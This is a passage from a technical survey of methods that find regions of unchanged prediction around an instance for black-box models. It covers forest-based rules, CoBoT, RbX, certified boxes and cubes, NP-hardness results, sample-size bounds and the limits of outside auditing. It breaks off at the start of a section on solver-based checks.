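The forest's splits also set the edges of the rule, so the method needs no bins. When the features outside S are ignored, each tree partitions the space spanned by S. The instance falls in one cell of each tree's partition, and these cells intersect in a small box on which the estimated probability is constant. The method merges this box with neighbouring boxes where the probability also reaches π, to form the largest rectangle it can.

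One test used a numeric output with a known formula: X1 + X2 if X5 is at most 0, and X3 + X4 otherwise. Another 95 features were noise. For an instance with X3 = −3.64, X4 = −4.41 and X5 = 0.68, the rule was

X5 > 0, −4.45 ≤ X4 ≤ −4.06, −3.67 ≤ X3 ≤ −3.58

The rule lets X5 take any positive value, since only its sign matters, and restricts the two features that the formula adds. The formula gives −8.05 for the instance and values between −8.12 and −7.64 for inputs that meet the rule.

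For a real regression problem, they used 10,886 records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and combined the rules from the training records into one model. The rules covered 78% of the test records, with a mean error of 29 bikes, compared with 25 for the forest. One rule predicts 20 rentals around 6 a.m. on working days. These results measure how well the rules forecast rentals, which is only indirect evidence that predictions in each region stay within the interval.

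On three classification datasets, the rules kept the prediction for 95% to 97% of the unseen inputs they covered. They were also much more stable than anchors, with an average of 1.1 to 1.5 different rules across 50 slightly altered copies of an instance, compared with 7 to 14 for Anchors. However, the black box in these tests was a random forest, and the method used that same forest to build its explanations. The results therefore don't show how well the rules would describe a neural network that a forest approximates less closely.

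Even there, the forest could misplace an edge. In a test with two interlocking half-moon shapes, one rule covered a slightly smaller region than it could have. Amoukou and Brunel attribute this to error in the forest.

### How far does consistency reach?

Amoukou and Brunel also prove that the forest's estimates converge to the true probabilities as the number of observations, n, grows. This is a broader guarantee than LORE's fidelity scores, which describe one finite neighbourhood, but it gives no error bound for a table of a given size. The theorem requires the number of observations in each leaf to grow slightly faster than √n, but does not specify the constant. In the test with the known formula, the minimum was 11 observations per leaf for 10,000 inputs.

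The theorem also assumes that the output has a continuous distribution when the features are fixed. This assumption suits noisy data such as actual bike rentals. But a black box always returns the same output for the same input, so the distribution has a jump once all its features are fixed. Class labels always produce jumps. A weaker result, for one output value at a time, may still hold away from the decision boundary. It would help least at the edges of a homogeneous box, because they often touch that boundary.

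### Boxes that must fit every recorded answer

LORE builds a new surrogate for each instance and then discards it. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose keeping one surrogate for as long as the black box is in use. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory must agree with everything observed but need not describe any hidden reality. Their surrogate must match every recorded prediction, and the CoBoT algorithm repairs it whenever a new prediction doesn't fit.

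For each observation, CoBoT uses LIME, a method that assigns weights to features, to select up to three features that most support the prediction. Each set of selected features has its own collection of boxes, which don't overlap, and each box has one class. A new observation can require three kinds of repair:

- If its set of features is new, CoBoT starts a collection with one box.
- If it lies outside every box in its collection, CoBoT tries to stretch a box of the right class to include it, and otherwise creates a new box.
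- If it lies in a box of the wrong class, CoBoT dissolves that box and redistributes its observations.

If two observations with different predictions have identical values on the selected features, CoBoT allows one more feature and rebuilds everything.

Müller and colleagues tested this on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age classes. After 4,177 observations, the surrogate had 20 boxes across 16 sets of features, and it matched every recorded prediction.

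These boxes are harder to interpret than they look. With 20 boxes in 16 collections, at least 12 collections have only one box and therefore only one class. For inputs in those collections, the set of features that LIME selects already determines the surrogate's prediction. A reader also can't tell from a box's ranges alone whether it applies to an input, because an input can satisfy the ranges but not belong to the box if LIME selects different features for it. Checking takes 5,000 queries per input at Müller and colleagues' settings, or about 21 million for the whole dataset.

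The surrogate has no guarantee for new inputs, and a stretched box may cover areas that nobody has queried. But the record of repairs gives some evidence about new inputs, because CoBoT checks each observation before using it to change the boxes. LORE's fidelity score, by contrast, uses inputs that the tree has already learned from. Only 187 of the 4,177 observations (4.5%) required a repair. An even smaller share fell into a box of the wrong class, since the repairs also include new sets of features and inputs outside every box.

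## Why is the largest box hard to find?

None of the searches described so far guarantees the largest box for the model itself. MaxBox comes closest, but its guarantee covers only the sample, and it may take too long to finish. Even with unlimited computing speed, a search would still have to query the model for its predictions one input at a time. The largest box may also cover only a small fraction of the inputs that share the prediction.

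### Finding a group of friends with a box

Even with the black box's answer for every point in a sample, the search still has to solve MaxBox's problem of finding the box that encloses the most positive points and no negative ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that MAIRE's problem takes this form when the precision threshold is 1. *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* shows that the problem is NP-hard when the number of features is unlimited. This means that a fast algorithm for it, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

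Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues (2011), in *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension*, give a proof that is easy to picture. It starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network of n people contains k people who all know one another. The proof turns this into a box problem with 2k features:

- Each of the k places in the group gets its own pair of features. On that pair, n positive points, one per person, lie along a falling diagonal. With four people, they are at (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), and all other features are 0.
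- A negative point lies between each two neighbours, for example at (1.5, 3.5). Any box that contains two people's points for the same place also contains one of these, so a valid box picks at most one person per place.
- For every two people who don't know each other, and every two places, a further negative point combines their coordinates. A box that contains the origin and both people's points also contains this one. The same kind of point prevents one person from filling two places.

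The origin is the last positive point, so a valid box can contain k + 1 positive points only if the k people it picks all know one another. With 100 people and groups of ten, the box problem has 20 features and 1,001 positive points, but there are about 17 trillion possible groups.

Requiring the box to contain the instance doesn't make the problem easy. Every box that reaches k + 1 points contains the origin, so the proof still works when the origin is the instance.

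NP-hardness is evidence of difficulty only as long as nobody finds a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The P versus NP question is whether such an algorithm exists, and it is still open according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity.

### A fixed number of features

If the number of features D is fixed, the problem is no longer NP-hard. There is always a best box with its edges at the coordinates of sample points, so a search can try every combination of those coordinates. Giannopoulos and colleagues credit Eckstein and colleagues with an algorithm that takes on the order of n^(2D+1) steps for n points. With 100 points, that is roughly 10^10 steps for two features and 10^38 for nine.

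An algorithm without D in the exponent of its running time is very unlikely to exist. Giannopoulos and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of features, so such an algorithm would also solve the clique problem with an exponent that doesn't depend on k. They also prove that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to D, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time.

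OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists lower bounds for finding cliques among the results that depended on it, and the sharper bound for boxes has also lost its support. The proofs of NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness do not use the hypothesis. The refutation also does not speed up any search for boxes today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

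All of these results concern the hardest inputs. Galatenko, Nersisyan and Zhuk (2019), in *NP-Hardness of the Problem of Optimal Box Positioning*, prove a related problem NP-hard but warn that it need not be hard on average. Their example is logical satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, which has an algorithm with polynomial average running time. A branch and bound search like MaxBox may therefore finish quickly on many real samples, but there is no guarantee that it will for a particular one.

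### Why the applicant makes approximation harder

A user might accept a box that is nearly the largest. For boxes ranked by volume, whether this makes the search easier depends on whether the box must contain a particular point.

Dumitrescu and Jiang (2009), in *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points*, look for the largest box anywhere in the unit cube that contains none of n given points, such as refused applications. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but their algorithm finds a box as close to the largest as the user likes, in nearly linear time when there are few features. Giannopoulos and colleagues also require the box to contain one corner of the cube. They prove, under the same assumption that makes W[1]-hard problems difficult, that an algorithm whose running time has an exponent independent of D cannot even guarantee a box within a factor of 2^n of the largest. With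 20 refused applications, that factor is about a million.

If the box did not have to contain the corner, a fairly large empty box would always exist. The n points divide the cube into n + 1 slabs along any one feature, and at least one slab has a volume of 1/(n + 1) or more. But refused points close to the corner can make every empty box that contains it tiny, and one of these boxes can still be a million times larger than another. The theorem applies directly to an applicant who has the lowest possible value on every feature, because that applicant is at the corner and an explanation always has to contain the instance.

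### One hidden block among 155 million

In the search described so far, the label of every point is known in advance. Havasi and colleagues prove a separate limit for a search that must query the model for each label.

In a small example with four features between 0 and 1, a value is "high" if it is at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise. All four features of the instance are low. A basic model gives the same prediction as long as at most one feature is high. The largest homogeneous box covers the full range of one feature and only the low values of the other three, so its volume is 0.5³ = 0.125.

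A variant of the basic model also keeps the prediction when one particular pair of features is high and the other two are low. Its largest box covers the full range of both features in the pair, which doubles the volume to 0.25. There are six possible pairs, so there are six variants. Each variant differs from the basic model only on inputs where exactly its own pair is high, so each query can test only one pair. The search can't detect the larger box until it tests the right pair.

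With D features, the proof uses groups of ⌊D/2⌋ features instead of pairs. The number of groups is C(D, ⌊D/2⌋), which is 252 for D = 10, 184,756 for D = 20 and about 155 million for D = 30. If the variant is chosen at random, a search needs about half as many queries as there are groups, on average. The cutoff for "high" can be any number r between 0 and 1, and a search that misses the hidden block returns a box r times the correct size, which is a hundred times too small when r = 0.01.

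Finding the largest box is still hard when we know the model is monotonic, as all the models in the proof are. Monotonic means that lowering a feature can never turn an approval into a refusal, so one query at a box's top corner is enough to check the whole box, as in the two-input loan model. But there may still be 155 million boxes to check.

### How far is an ordinary model from the worst case?

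The proof uses extreme models in which any group of fewer than ⌊D/2⌋ features can vary freely, so testing such groups gives no clue to where the hidden block is. With 30 features, this requires 15 of them to interact in a way that tests on any 14 can't detect. Few people would expect this of a credit model, though that is a judgement rather than a theorem.

Havasi and colleagues rely on such clues in their divide-and-conquer algorithm, which finds boxes for small groups of features and then merges them. With unlimited samples and computation, the algorithm would find the largest box for any "nested" model, one in which the largest box for a set of features always lies inside the largest box for each of its subsets. They note that linear conditions are nested but some models are not.

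The algorithm was also tested on an artificial model with 30 features, for which the largest homogeneous box could be calculated. It matched that box's volume after about 600,000 queries, less than 1% of the theorem's 155 million. On a random forest trained on a cancer dataset with 30 features, it used about 245,000 queries, but the size of the largest box is unknown. With ten features, the theorem's bound is only 252 queries, which is no obstacle. The algorithm made about 52,000 queries, some 200 times that number, on a diabetes dataset with ten features.

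The theorem also covers only boxes with a precision of exactly 1. Havasi and colleagues write that lower thresholds are similar or worse, but they don't prove it, and some of their examples become easy at a lower threshold. With D = 30 and r = 0.5, the hidden block makes up 0.003% of the box it completes, so a search with a threshold of 99% could return that box without finding the block. A smaller r gives the block a larger share, so other examples may stay hard.

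### Corners that no box can reach

Even a perfect search can return a disappointing box. Extend the loan model to D features, so that the black box approves every input in the unit cube with x1 + … + xD ≤ 1. The approved region has a volume of 1/D!. As with two features, a box is homogeneous if its upper edges add up to at most 1. Their product is largest when all of them equal 1/D, which gives a volume of 1/D^D. The largest box therefore holds

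D! / D^D

of the approved region. If the instance lies outside this box, the largest box that contains her is smaller still.

With ten features, this model approves less than a millionth of all inputs, so it may seem contrived. The last column of the table therefore shows a model that approves half of all inputs, those whose values average at most 0.5. Its largest box has a side of 0.5 on every feature.

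| Features | Share of the region, sum at most 1 | Share of the region, average at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 25% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.000002% | 0.0002% |

Much of this loss comes from requiring a precision of 1. In the second model with ten features, a box with a side of about 0.77 has a precision of 95% and holds about 14% of the approved region, compared with 0.2% at a precision of 1. Few inputs have high values on all ten features, so the refused corner takes up little of the box. With two features, lowering the precision to 95% enlarged the box by only 41%.

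### Cutting along the slope

The single condition x1 + … + xD ≤ 1 describes the whole approved region, however many features there are. RbX, the method by Lemhadri and colleagues, builds a polytope out of such conditions:

1. Take a set of representative inputs, such as the training data, and rescale the features to have the same spread. Keep only the inputs whose predictions fall outside the closeness interval.
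2. Move each of these inputs in a straight line towards the instance until its prediction is about to enter the interval. Halving the distance repeatedly finds this boundary point quickly.
3. Choose the boundary point nearest to the instance. Move each feature slightly up and down to estimate the slope of the output there, and place a flat face through the point at right angles to the slope.
4. Discard all boundary points on or beyond the face. Return to step 3 with those that remain, and stop when none are left.

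Each round discards at least the point it used, so the procedure ends. In the published settings, each face takes 20 queries per feature. For the loan model, if the first face is accurate, it is the line x1 + x2 = 1 and eliminates every boundary point at once. The polytope is then the entire approved triangle, which has twice the area of the largest box.

Lemhadri and colleagues count outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 as unchanged for their product model, x1 times x2. RbX stops after four faces, which form a diamond with corners about 1.4 from the instance at (0, 0). The diamond's area is about 4, whereas a homogeneous box around the instance can have an area of at most 2. The true region extends without limit along both axes, so the diamond still misses the parts beyond its corners.

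RbX is greedy, since it starts with the nearest boundary point and never revisits a face. It does not look for the largest polytope, which would be at least as hard to find as the largest box. Giannopoulos and colleagues note that their clique proof also works for convex sets. The polytope RbX builds also has no guaranteed precision. If the true region were a disc, each face would touch it from outside, so the polytope would include some inputs just beyond the rim that have a different prediction.

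### Escape distances

A polytope is hard to read because a typical face adds multiples of years, euros and months. A face such as "the requested sum plus the debt is at most 1" is clearer because both amounts are money. With 23 features, six faces can have 138 coefficients, while a box has 46 bounds. The acceptable range for one feature also depends on the values of all the others. The method can't handle a feature such as housing, because a slope needs values with an order.

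Lemhadri and colleagues therefore summarise the polytope with one number per feature, the escape distance. This is how far that feature alone must move, in the shorter direction, to leave the polytope. If all features are on the same scale, a short escape distance means the feature is important.

The main example for RbX is a decision tree trained on 23 features of credit applicants. For one applicant with a poor rating, RbX produced six faces. The escape distance was 2.5 points for an external risk score, 0.58 months for the time since the last credit inquiry, and infinite for every other feature. No change to a single feature could have improved the rating, so a method that varies one feature at a time would have found nothing.

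For the same reason, a user can't treat an escape distance as advice on how to change the prediction. Raising the risk score by slightly more than 2.5 takes the applicant out of the polytope, but the tree still gives her a poor rating. A user also can't turn the distances back into a box, because each distance holds only if the other features stay the same.

The method does guarantee what Lemhadri and colleagues call sparsity, meaning that a feature the model never uses gets no importance. Changing such a feature never changes the output, so for any sample its estimated slope is 0, no face tilts in its direction, and its escape distance is infinite. MaxBox, by contrast, can restrict an unused feature by chance, as it did with the reference number on the loan applications. Lemhadri and colleagues ran LIME 1,000 times on the credit applicant, and in 46 runs it ranked a feature that the tree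 never uses above one that the tree does use.

### How hard is an "even if" statement?

The survey by Artelt and colleagues compares how hard it is to compute two kinds of semifactual: the largest change that keeps the prediction and the smallest set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. Such a set defines a homogeneous box in which every feature is either fixed or completely free.

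| Model | Largest change | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (perceptron) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A free binary decision diagram resembles a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. The complexity class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. For a neural network, one query is enough to check a proposed change, but checking a proposed set requires ruling out every combination of values for the free features that would change the prediction. A linear classifier avoids this difficulty because each feature contributes separately to the score, so the search can free features one at a time, starting with those that could reduce the margin least, and stop before the prediction could change.

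These results assume that the algorithm can read the model, so a method that can only query it has less information. Almost all of them also concern features with two values, and Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored. For counterfactuals, they prove that even very rough approximations cannot be computed in polynomial time for several kinds of model unless P = NP. They found no such results for semifactuals, so it is still unknown whether a nearly smallest sufficient set is any easier to find.

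## What can a finite number of queries guarantee?

Finding the largest box can take more queries than anyone could make, but a few hundred are enough to check a given box, however many features the model has.

### A test that permits no exceptions

Fix a box, draw M inputs uniformly from it, and query the black box on each. The box passes only if every input keeps the instance's prediction. If its true precision is below ρ, each input keeps the prediction with a probability below ρ, so the box passes with a probability below ρ^M. To hold this probability to δ or less, the test needs

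M ≥ log δ / log ρ

| Required precision ρ | Confidence 1 − δ | Samples M |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level takes few additional samples, but cutting the permitted share of exceptions to a tenth takes ten times as many. No finite number of samples guarantees a precision of 100%, because they can always miss a small enough exception. Ruling out every exception requires some knowledge of the model's internals.

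*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) traces the test to work on tolerance limits that Wilks published in 1942. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check whether a prediction stays the same when an explanation includes a few more features. The second paper also gives the sample size for estimating a precision, which is harder than showing that it exceeds a threshold. Its formula requires 26,492 samples for 99% confidence that the estimate is within one percentage point of the true value.

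The confidence level describes the test, not any particular box. At most one in a hundred boxes with a precision below 99% will pass, but if nearly all the candidates are below 99%, most of the boxes that pass may be too.

### What the other 1% can contain

In the two-input loan model, the 1% of the box where exceptions occur is a thin sliver at its edge. With more features, 1% of the volume can extend much further. If the exceptions form a smaller box inside the certified one, then with ten features its sides can be 63% as long as those of the certified box, and with thirty features 86%.

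This inner box could even surround the instance. Most people who closely resemble the applicant would then get a different decision, even though the certified box has a precision of 99%. The test can't rule this out, because it counts exceptions without regard to where they are. Real applicants also aren't spread uniformly over a box, so the share who are exceptions may be far from 1%.

### Testing one box after another

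The formula assumes that someone fixes the box before drawing the samples. But a search tests candidate boxes one after another and returns one that passes. If it tests 100 boxes with precisions just under 99%, using 459 new samples for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

The usual remedy is to divide δ among the tests. With 100 tests, each gets a δ of 0.0001 and needs 917 samples, and the chance that any bad box passes is then at most 1%. Each test needs only twice as many samples because M depends on the logarithm of δ.

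A search rarely knows in advance how many tests it will need. Havasi and colleagues therefore give test number i the share

δ_i = δ / [ S × i × log²(i + 1) ]

where the constant S makes all the shares add up to δ, even if the tests go on forever. For 99% precision and 99% confidence, the first test needs 507 samples, the tenth 983, the hundredth 1,343 and the thousandth 1,652.

Many researchers skip this correction when they search many candidates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on claims about the inner workings of neural networks, recommends that they either make the correction or say plainly that their results are optimistic.

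### Building a box from single features

In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, an input z counts as faithful if the surrogate g is within ε of the black box f at z, that is, if |f(z) − g(z)| < ε. If g always returns f(x), the prediction for the instance x, the condition becomes |f(z) − f(x)| < ε. The box is then a region of unchanged prediction, where "unchanged" means within ε of f(x).

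Havasi and colleagues report that the obvious search fails when there are many features. This search samples the whole input space, runs MaxBox on the sample, and tests the resulting box. The samples leave large gaps, MaxBox finds a box that fits into them, and the box's precision is almost always close to zero.

Their algorithm approaches the full box in stages:

1. For each feature, find an interval over which it can vary while all the others stay at the instance's values.
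2. Combine single features into small groups and small groups into larger ones, until one group contains every feature. The intervals already found limit the search at each stage.
3. When merging two groups, add the features of one to the other one at a time, so that the space to search grows gradually.

Every stage uses the same routine. It samples inputs within the current limits until it has N faithful ones and runs MaxBox for at most T steps. It then extends each edge of the box until it reaches an unfaithful point or a limit, and tests the box on fresh samples. If any of these samples are unfaithful, the routine adds them to MaxBox's negative points and searches again.

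For the loan applicant at (0.2, 0.3), the first stage allows a requested sum of up to 0.7 and a debt of up to 0.8. Suppose MaxBox then proposes the box it found earlier from eight points, with limits of 0.65 and 0.60. Its precision is 92%, so a test with about 750 samples would find around 60 refused inputs, all between the diagonal and the box's top right corner. The next box has to avoid all 60, so its corner will be closer to the diagonal.

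This test covers the whole box, whereas the correction step of Dandl and colleagues tests only slices at the edges. The search can't end until a test finds no exceptions.

The count i in the formula for δ_i includes every test at every stage, but only tests in the last stage can produce the final box. Restarting the count at the start of that stage would save samples without weakening the guarantee.

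### How large are the boxes?

Havasi and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simple methods at 99% precision and 99% confidence. The radial method takes all points within some distance of the instance and increases that distance while the region passes the test. The greedy method starts with a small box and moves its sides outwards in steps while the box passes. The black box was a random forest, the surrogate was linear, and the figures are averages over 20 instances. Volumes are given as base-10 logarithms, with each feature measured in standard deviations.

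| Dataset | Features | Radial volume | Greedy volume | Divide-and-conquer volume | Radial queries | Greedy queries | Divide-and-conquer queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 56,000 | 187,000 | 16,000 |
| Diabetes | 10 | −2.7 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 57,000 | 498,000 | 52,000 |
| Boston | 13 | −5.7 | −0.4 | 5.5 | 55,000 | 678,000 | 75,000 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 64,000 | 688,000 | 70,000 |
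| Cancer | 30 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 20.9 | 67,000 | 1,700,000 | 245,000 |

On the cancer data, the divide-and-conquer boxes have about 500 trillion times the volume of the greedy ones. With 30 features, that means a typical side is only about three times as long. On iris, a typical side is 1.4 times as long.

According to the paper, the new algorithm needs the fewest queries on four of the five datasets. This is true for decision-tree surrogates, but with the linear surrogates in the table, the radial method needed fewer queries on three datasets.

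Another test used artificially clustered data and measured how much of the instance's own cluster each region contained. With two features, the divide-and-conquer boxes contained 82% of the cluster, the greedy boxes 67% and the radial regions 8%. With ten features, the shares fell to 53%, 14% and 0.5%.

These are weak baselines. Havasi and colleagues say that the most closely related methods handle only categorical data, but they also cite MAIRE and the methods of Dandl and colleagues, which accept numeric features too. The results show that a careful search beats a naive one under the same test, but not how it compares with other careful searches.

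### Can a box expose a misleading explanation?

A bank might claim that its model ignores some feature and offer an explanation that gives the feature zero weight. Havasi and colleagues tested whether the box would reveal a false claim. For each dataset, they took an influential feature and a linear surrogate that ignored it. They computed boxes for two models, one that ignored the feature as claimed and one that used it. On all five datasets, the box was clearly shorter along that feature for the model that used it.

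The test was easier because the experiment kept only instances where the surrogate disagreed with the dishonest model over a large part of the feature's range, even with all other features held fixed. Varying that one feature would have exposed the same false claims with far fewer queries. A box would be more useful where the feature matters only in combination with others, but the experiment doesn't test that case separately.

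A wide interval has passed the test, so it supports the claim that the feature makes little difference within the box. A narrow interval doesn't show that the feature matters, because the search may have failed to find a wider one. This happened on the Boston data, where one box was narrow along the feature although the model was honest.

### The price of a strict test

A test that rejects a box after a single exception also rejects many good boxes. A box with 99.9% precision has only a tenth of the exceptions the user permits, yet it passes a test of 459 samples only 63% of the time and one of 1,652 samples 19% of the time. The boxes that pass are much more precise than the user asked for. Havasi and colleagues measured a typical precision of about 99.99%.

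Purer boxes are smaller, as the artificial model with 30 features from the previous section shows. An input to this model is faithful if the absolute values of the first fifteen features add up to less than 7.5, and the other fifteen features have no effect. The largest homogeneous box has a log-volume of 22.2, whereas the algorithm, with its best settings, found a less pure box with a log-volume of 23.9 after about a million queries.

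The paper's log-volume of 33.6 for the largest box with 99% precision is too high. It would mean that the strict test reduces the volume by almost ten orders of magnitude. The largest homogeneous box has sides of length 1 on the fifteen features that matter. Doubling all fifteen sides adds only 15 × log₁₀ 2, or 4.5, to the log-volume and lowers the precision to 50%. At 99% precision, the sides can be about 1.49 long, which gives a log-volume just under 25.

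The strict test therefore reduces the box's volume by a factor of about seven, which shortens each side that matters by roughly 14%. The search did very well, because the box it found has a log-volume of about 23.9, the same as the best box with a precision of 99.99%.

Allowing one exception in the test would recover some of the loss. The test would then need 662 samples instead of 459 for the same guarantee, and a box with a precision of 99.9% would pass 86% of the time.

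### The largest cube around the instance

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for a cube centred on the instance, so they need to find only its width instead of a box's 2D edges (two per feature). Like Havasi and colleagues, they certify where an explanation agrees with the model. Every input in the cube must have a fidelity of at least θ, where fidelity is 1 minus the gap between the explanation's output and the model's. A constant explanation again gives the unchanged-prediction case.

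The search tests a cube and, if it finds no violation, tries a larger one. If it finds one, it tries a smaller cube. Each new cube contains the last one that passed, so the search only queries the shell between them. The paper offers three ways to spend the queries:

- **Uniform:** sample evenly from the shell.
- **Incremental:** pick random centres and sample a cloud of points around each, with more centres and fewer points per centre in each round.
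- **Adaptive:** start the same way, but repeatedly drop half of the centres and keep those whose clouds had the lowest fidelity, so that more queries go where a violation seems close.

The adaptive strategy needs a graded score. If the black box returns only class labels and the explanation is constant, every input that keeps the prediction has the same fidelity, so there is no basis for choosing one cloud over another until a query hits a violation.

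For a uniform sample of Q queries, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the lowest fidelity in the sample is within ε of the true minimum with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−Q × F)

where F is the share of the shell whose fidelity is within ε of the minimum. If fidelity can only be 0 or 1 and the shell contains violations, F is simply the share of inputs that violate. With F at 1% and 459 queries, the chance of missing every violation is about 1%, as in the basic test.

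But in the basic test the user chooses which share of exceptions to rule out, whereas F depends on the model and is unknown. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the fidelities they have sampled. Those fidelities don't reflect a pocket of violations that no query has hit, so the estimate can be most misleading when the search has failed.

### Did the cubes have the right size?

The synthetic experiments use a model for which the correct half-width is 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per region, all three strategies came within about 11% of that value. The uniform strategy took about 5 seconds and the adaptive one 88 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser that the researchers adapted to the task took 73 minutes.

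One result casts doubt on the estimated guarantees. With ten features and 10,000 queries, the incremental strategy returned an average half-width of 0.117, but the correct value is 0.1. A cube of that size contains inputs with a fidelity of 0.71, below the threshold of 0.75. Yet the estimated probability that the search had come within 0.01 of the true minimum was 1.000.

The sampling probably does not explain the accuracy with 10,000 features either. Near the instance, the model's output is the sum of its inputs, so as the cube grows, violations first appear at two opposite corners. Even in a cube ten times too wide, a uniform sample would reveal a violation only if the sum of its inputs fell 17 standard deviations from the average.

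The rule for shrinking the cube is a likelier explanation. When the search finds a violating input, it takes that input's smallest coordinate above the half-width already certified and never looks beyond that value again. If the input comes from a cube with a half-width of 1, its smallest coordinate is about 1/(d + 1) on average, which happens to be close to the correct half-width. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the largest or the average coordinate instead, the search overestimated the half-width in high dimensions.

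### What a centred cube gives up

A cube must extend equally far in every direction, so the nearest change in prediction limits all of its sides. For the loan applicant at (0.2, 0.3), the largest cube has a half-width of 0.25 and covers an area of 0.225 within the unit square, nearly as much as the largest box, which covers 0.25. The applicant at (0.49, 0.50) is so close to refusal that her largest cube has a half-width of 0.005 and an area of 0.0001. The largest box also contains her, and its area is 2,500 times that of her cube.

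A cube also can't cover a feature's full range just because the model doesn't use that feature. Its shape depends on the features' units, unlike the ranking of boxes by volume.

An experiment on credit data with 23 features suggests that the cubes can be very small. Dhurandhar and colleagues wanted to save queries by reusing one applicant's explanation for others inside the same cube. They counted an applicant as covered if their values for the 60% of features that mattered most to the explanation fell within the cube's limits. About a tenth as many explanations were then enough for the whole dataset. When they required 80% of the features, the cubes covered almost no other applicants.

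The paper notes that the main theory should also apply to boxes with unequal sides, with some extra bookkeeping. The search would be much harder, though. If a cube contains a violation, so does every larger cube around the same instance, so the search can use a single number. Boxes whose sides vary independently have no such order, and the lower bound on queries then applies.

### Many candidates, one sample

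Later methods differ mainly in how they handle the large number of candidates. Marzari and colleagues want to describe all the inputs to which a neural network gives a certain answer. They fit randomised decision trees to the network's predictions and collect the leaves that contain only examples with that answer. They test each leaf on fresh uniform samples and discard it if the network gives any of them a different answer. An accepted leaf could explain any instance inside it, but some instances may not fall in any accepted leaf.

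The algorithm uses the full δ for every leaf, so at δ = 0.01, about ten of 1,000 leaves with a precision just below the threshold could pass. The algorithm also skips the fresh test when a leaf already contains enough training examples. Those examples are weaker evidence because the leaf was fitted to them.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that one sample can be large enough to judge all candidates at once, without separate tests. Their explanations are weighted sums of at most k yes-or-no features, and each sum must equal the model's output at the instance. The region consists of all inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance, so a change in one feature can offset a change in another. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

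The guarantee limits how much the model's output varies within the region. For a classifier, this is the share of inputs that get a different prediction, and it is at most

(1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

The fidelity error is the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the model's output, divided by four. The bound multiplies this error by a factor that depends on σ, the parameter that controls how closely the random inputs resemble the instance. At σ = 0 the inputs are uniform, and the factor is 32 for an explanation with five features, so a fidelity error of 5% guarantees nothing. At σ = 3 the factor falls to 1.28, but each feature changes with a probability of under 5%. If the model has ten features, 62% of the random inputs are exact copies of the instance. The bound is therefore tight mainly for inputs that have hardly changed.

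*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) lets the user set how reliably the selected parts of an image must reproduce the prediction. It uses conformal prediction, which calibrates error rates on examples. Such guarantees normally hold on average over new cases, so they are less informative about any single image than a test of that image's own region.

### Checking a box without choosing the queries

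All these guarantees are easy to obtain because someone can send the model any input they like. A rejected applicant or a consumer group usually can't do this and sees only the decisions and explanations that real people received. The bank may also have reasons to make its explanations look better than they are.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that the amount of data such outsiders need to verify explanations is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. The proof uses boxes with constant predictions, so it applies directly to regions of unchanged prediction.

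The model with ten features approves everyone whose values average at most 0.5. If applicants are spread uniformly, its largest homogeneous box contains one in 1,024 applicants. The bank can test the box with 459 queries, but outsiders would have to collect about 470,000 decisions to get 459 from inside it. With twenty features, they would need about 480 million.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct cases in which outsiders can't check explanations by combining weak evidence from many boxes, because a handful of observations per box give no information about whether the explanations are accurate. They conclude that a collective of users can't check the explanations in high dimensions, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

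Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, study how much data it takes to estimate the average label in every instance's region. The task is easier when the regions overlap. If they are all the same, one estimate covers every instance. The task is difficult when many instances all lie outside one another's regions, as happens when a bank gives each applicant a small box of her own.

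## What can be proved when the model's internals are known?

No finite number of queries can rule out every exception inside a box, but a solver with access to the model's internals sometimes can. A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions and returns either a solution or a proof that none exists. Logic-based methods use one to look for a counterexample, an input inside the box with a different prediction. If the solver proves there is none, the box is homogeneous, and the result needs no confidence level. These methods need the whole model, so they can't replace query-only methods, but they can find the answer a query-only method should have given.

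### Searching for a counterexample

The solver receives conditions that describe the model, the box and a changed prediction. For the two-input loan model and the square with side 0.5, these are

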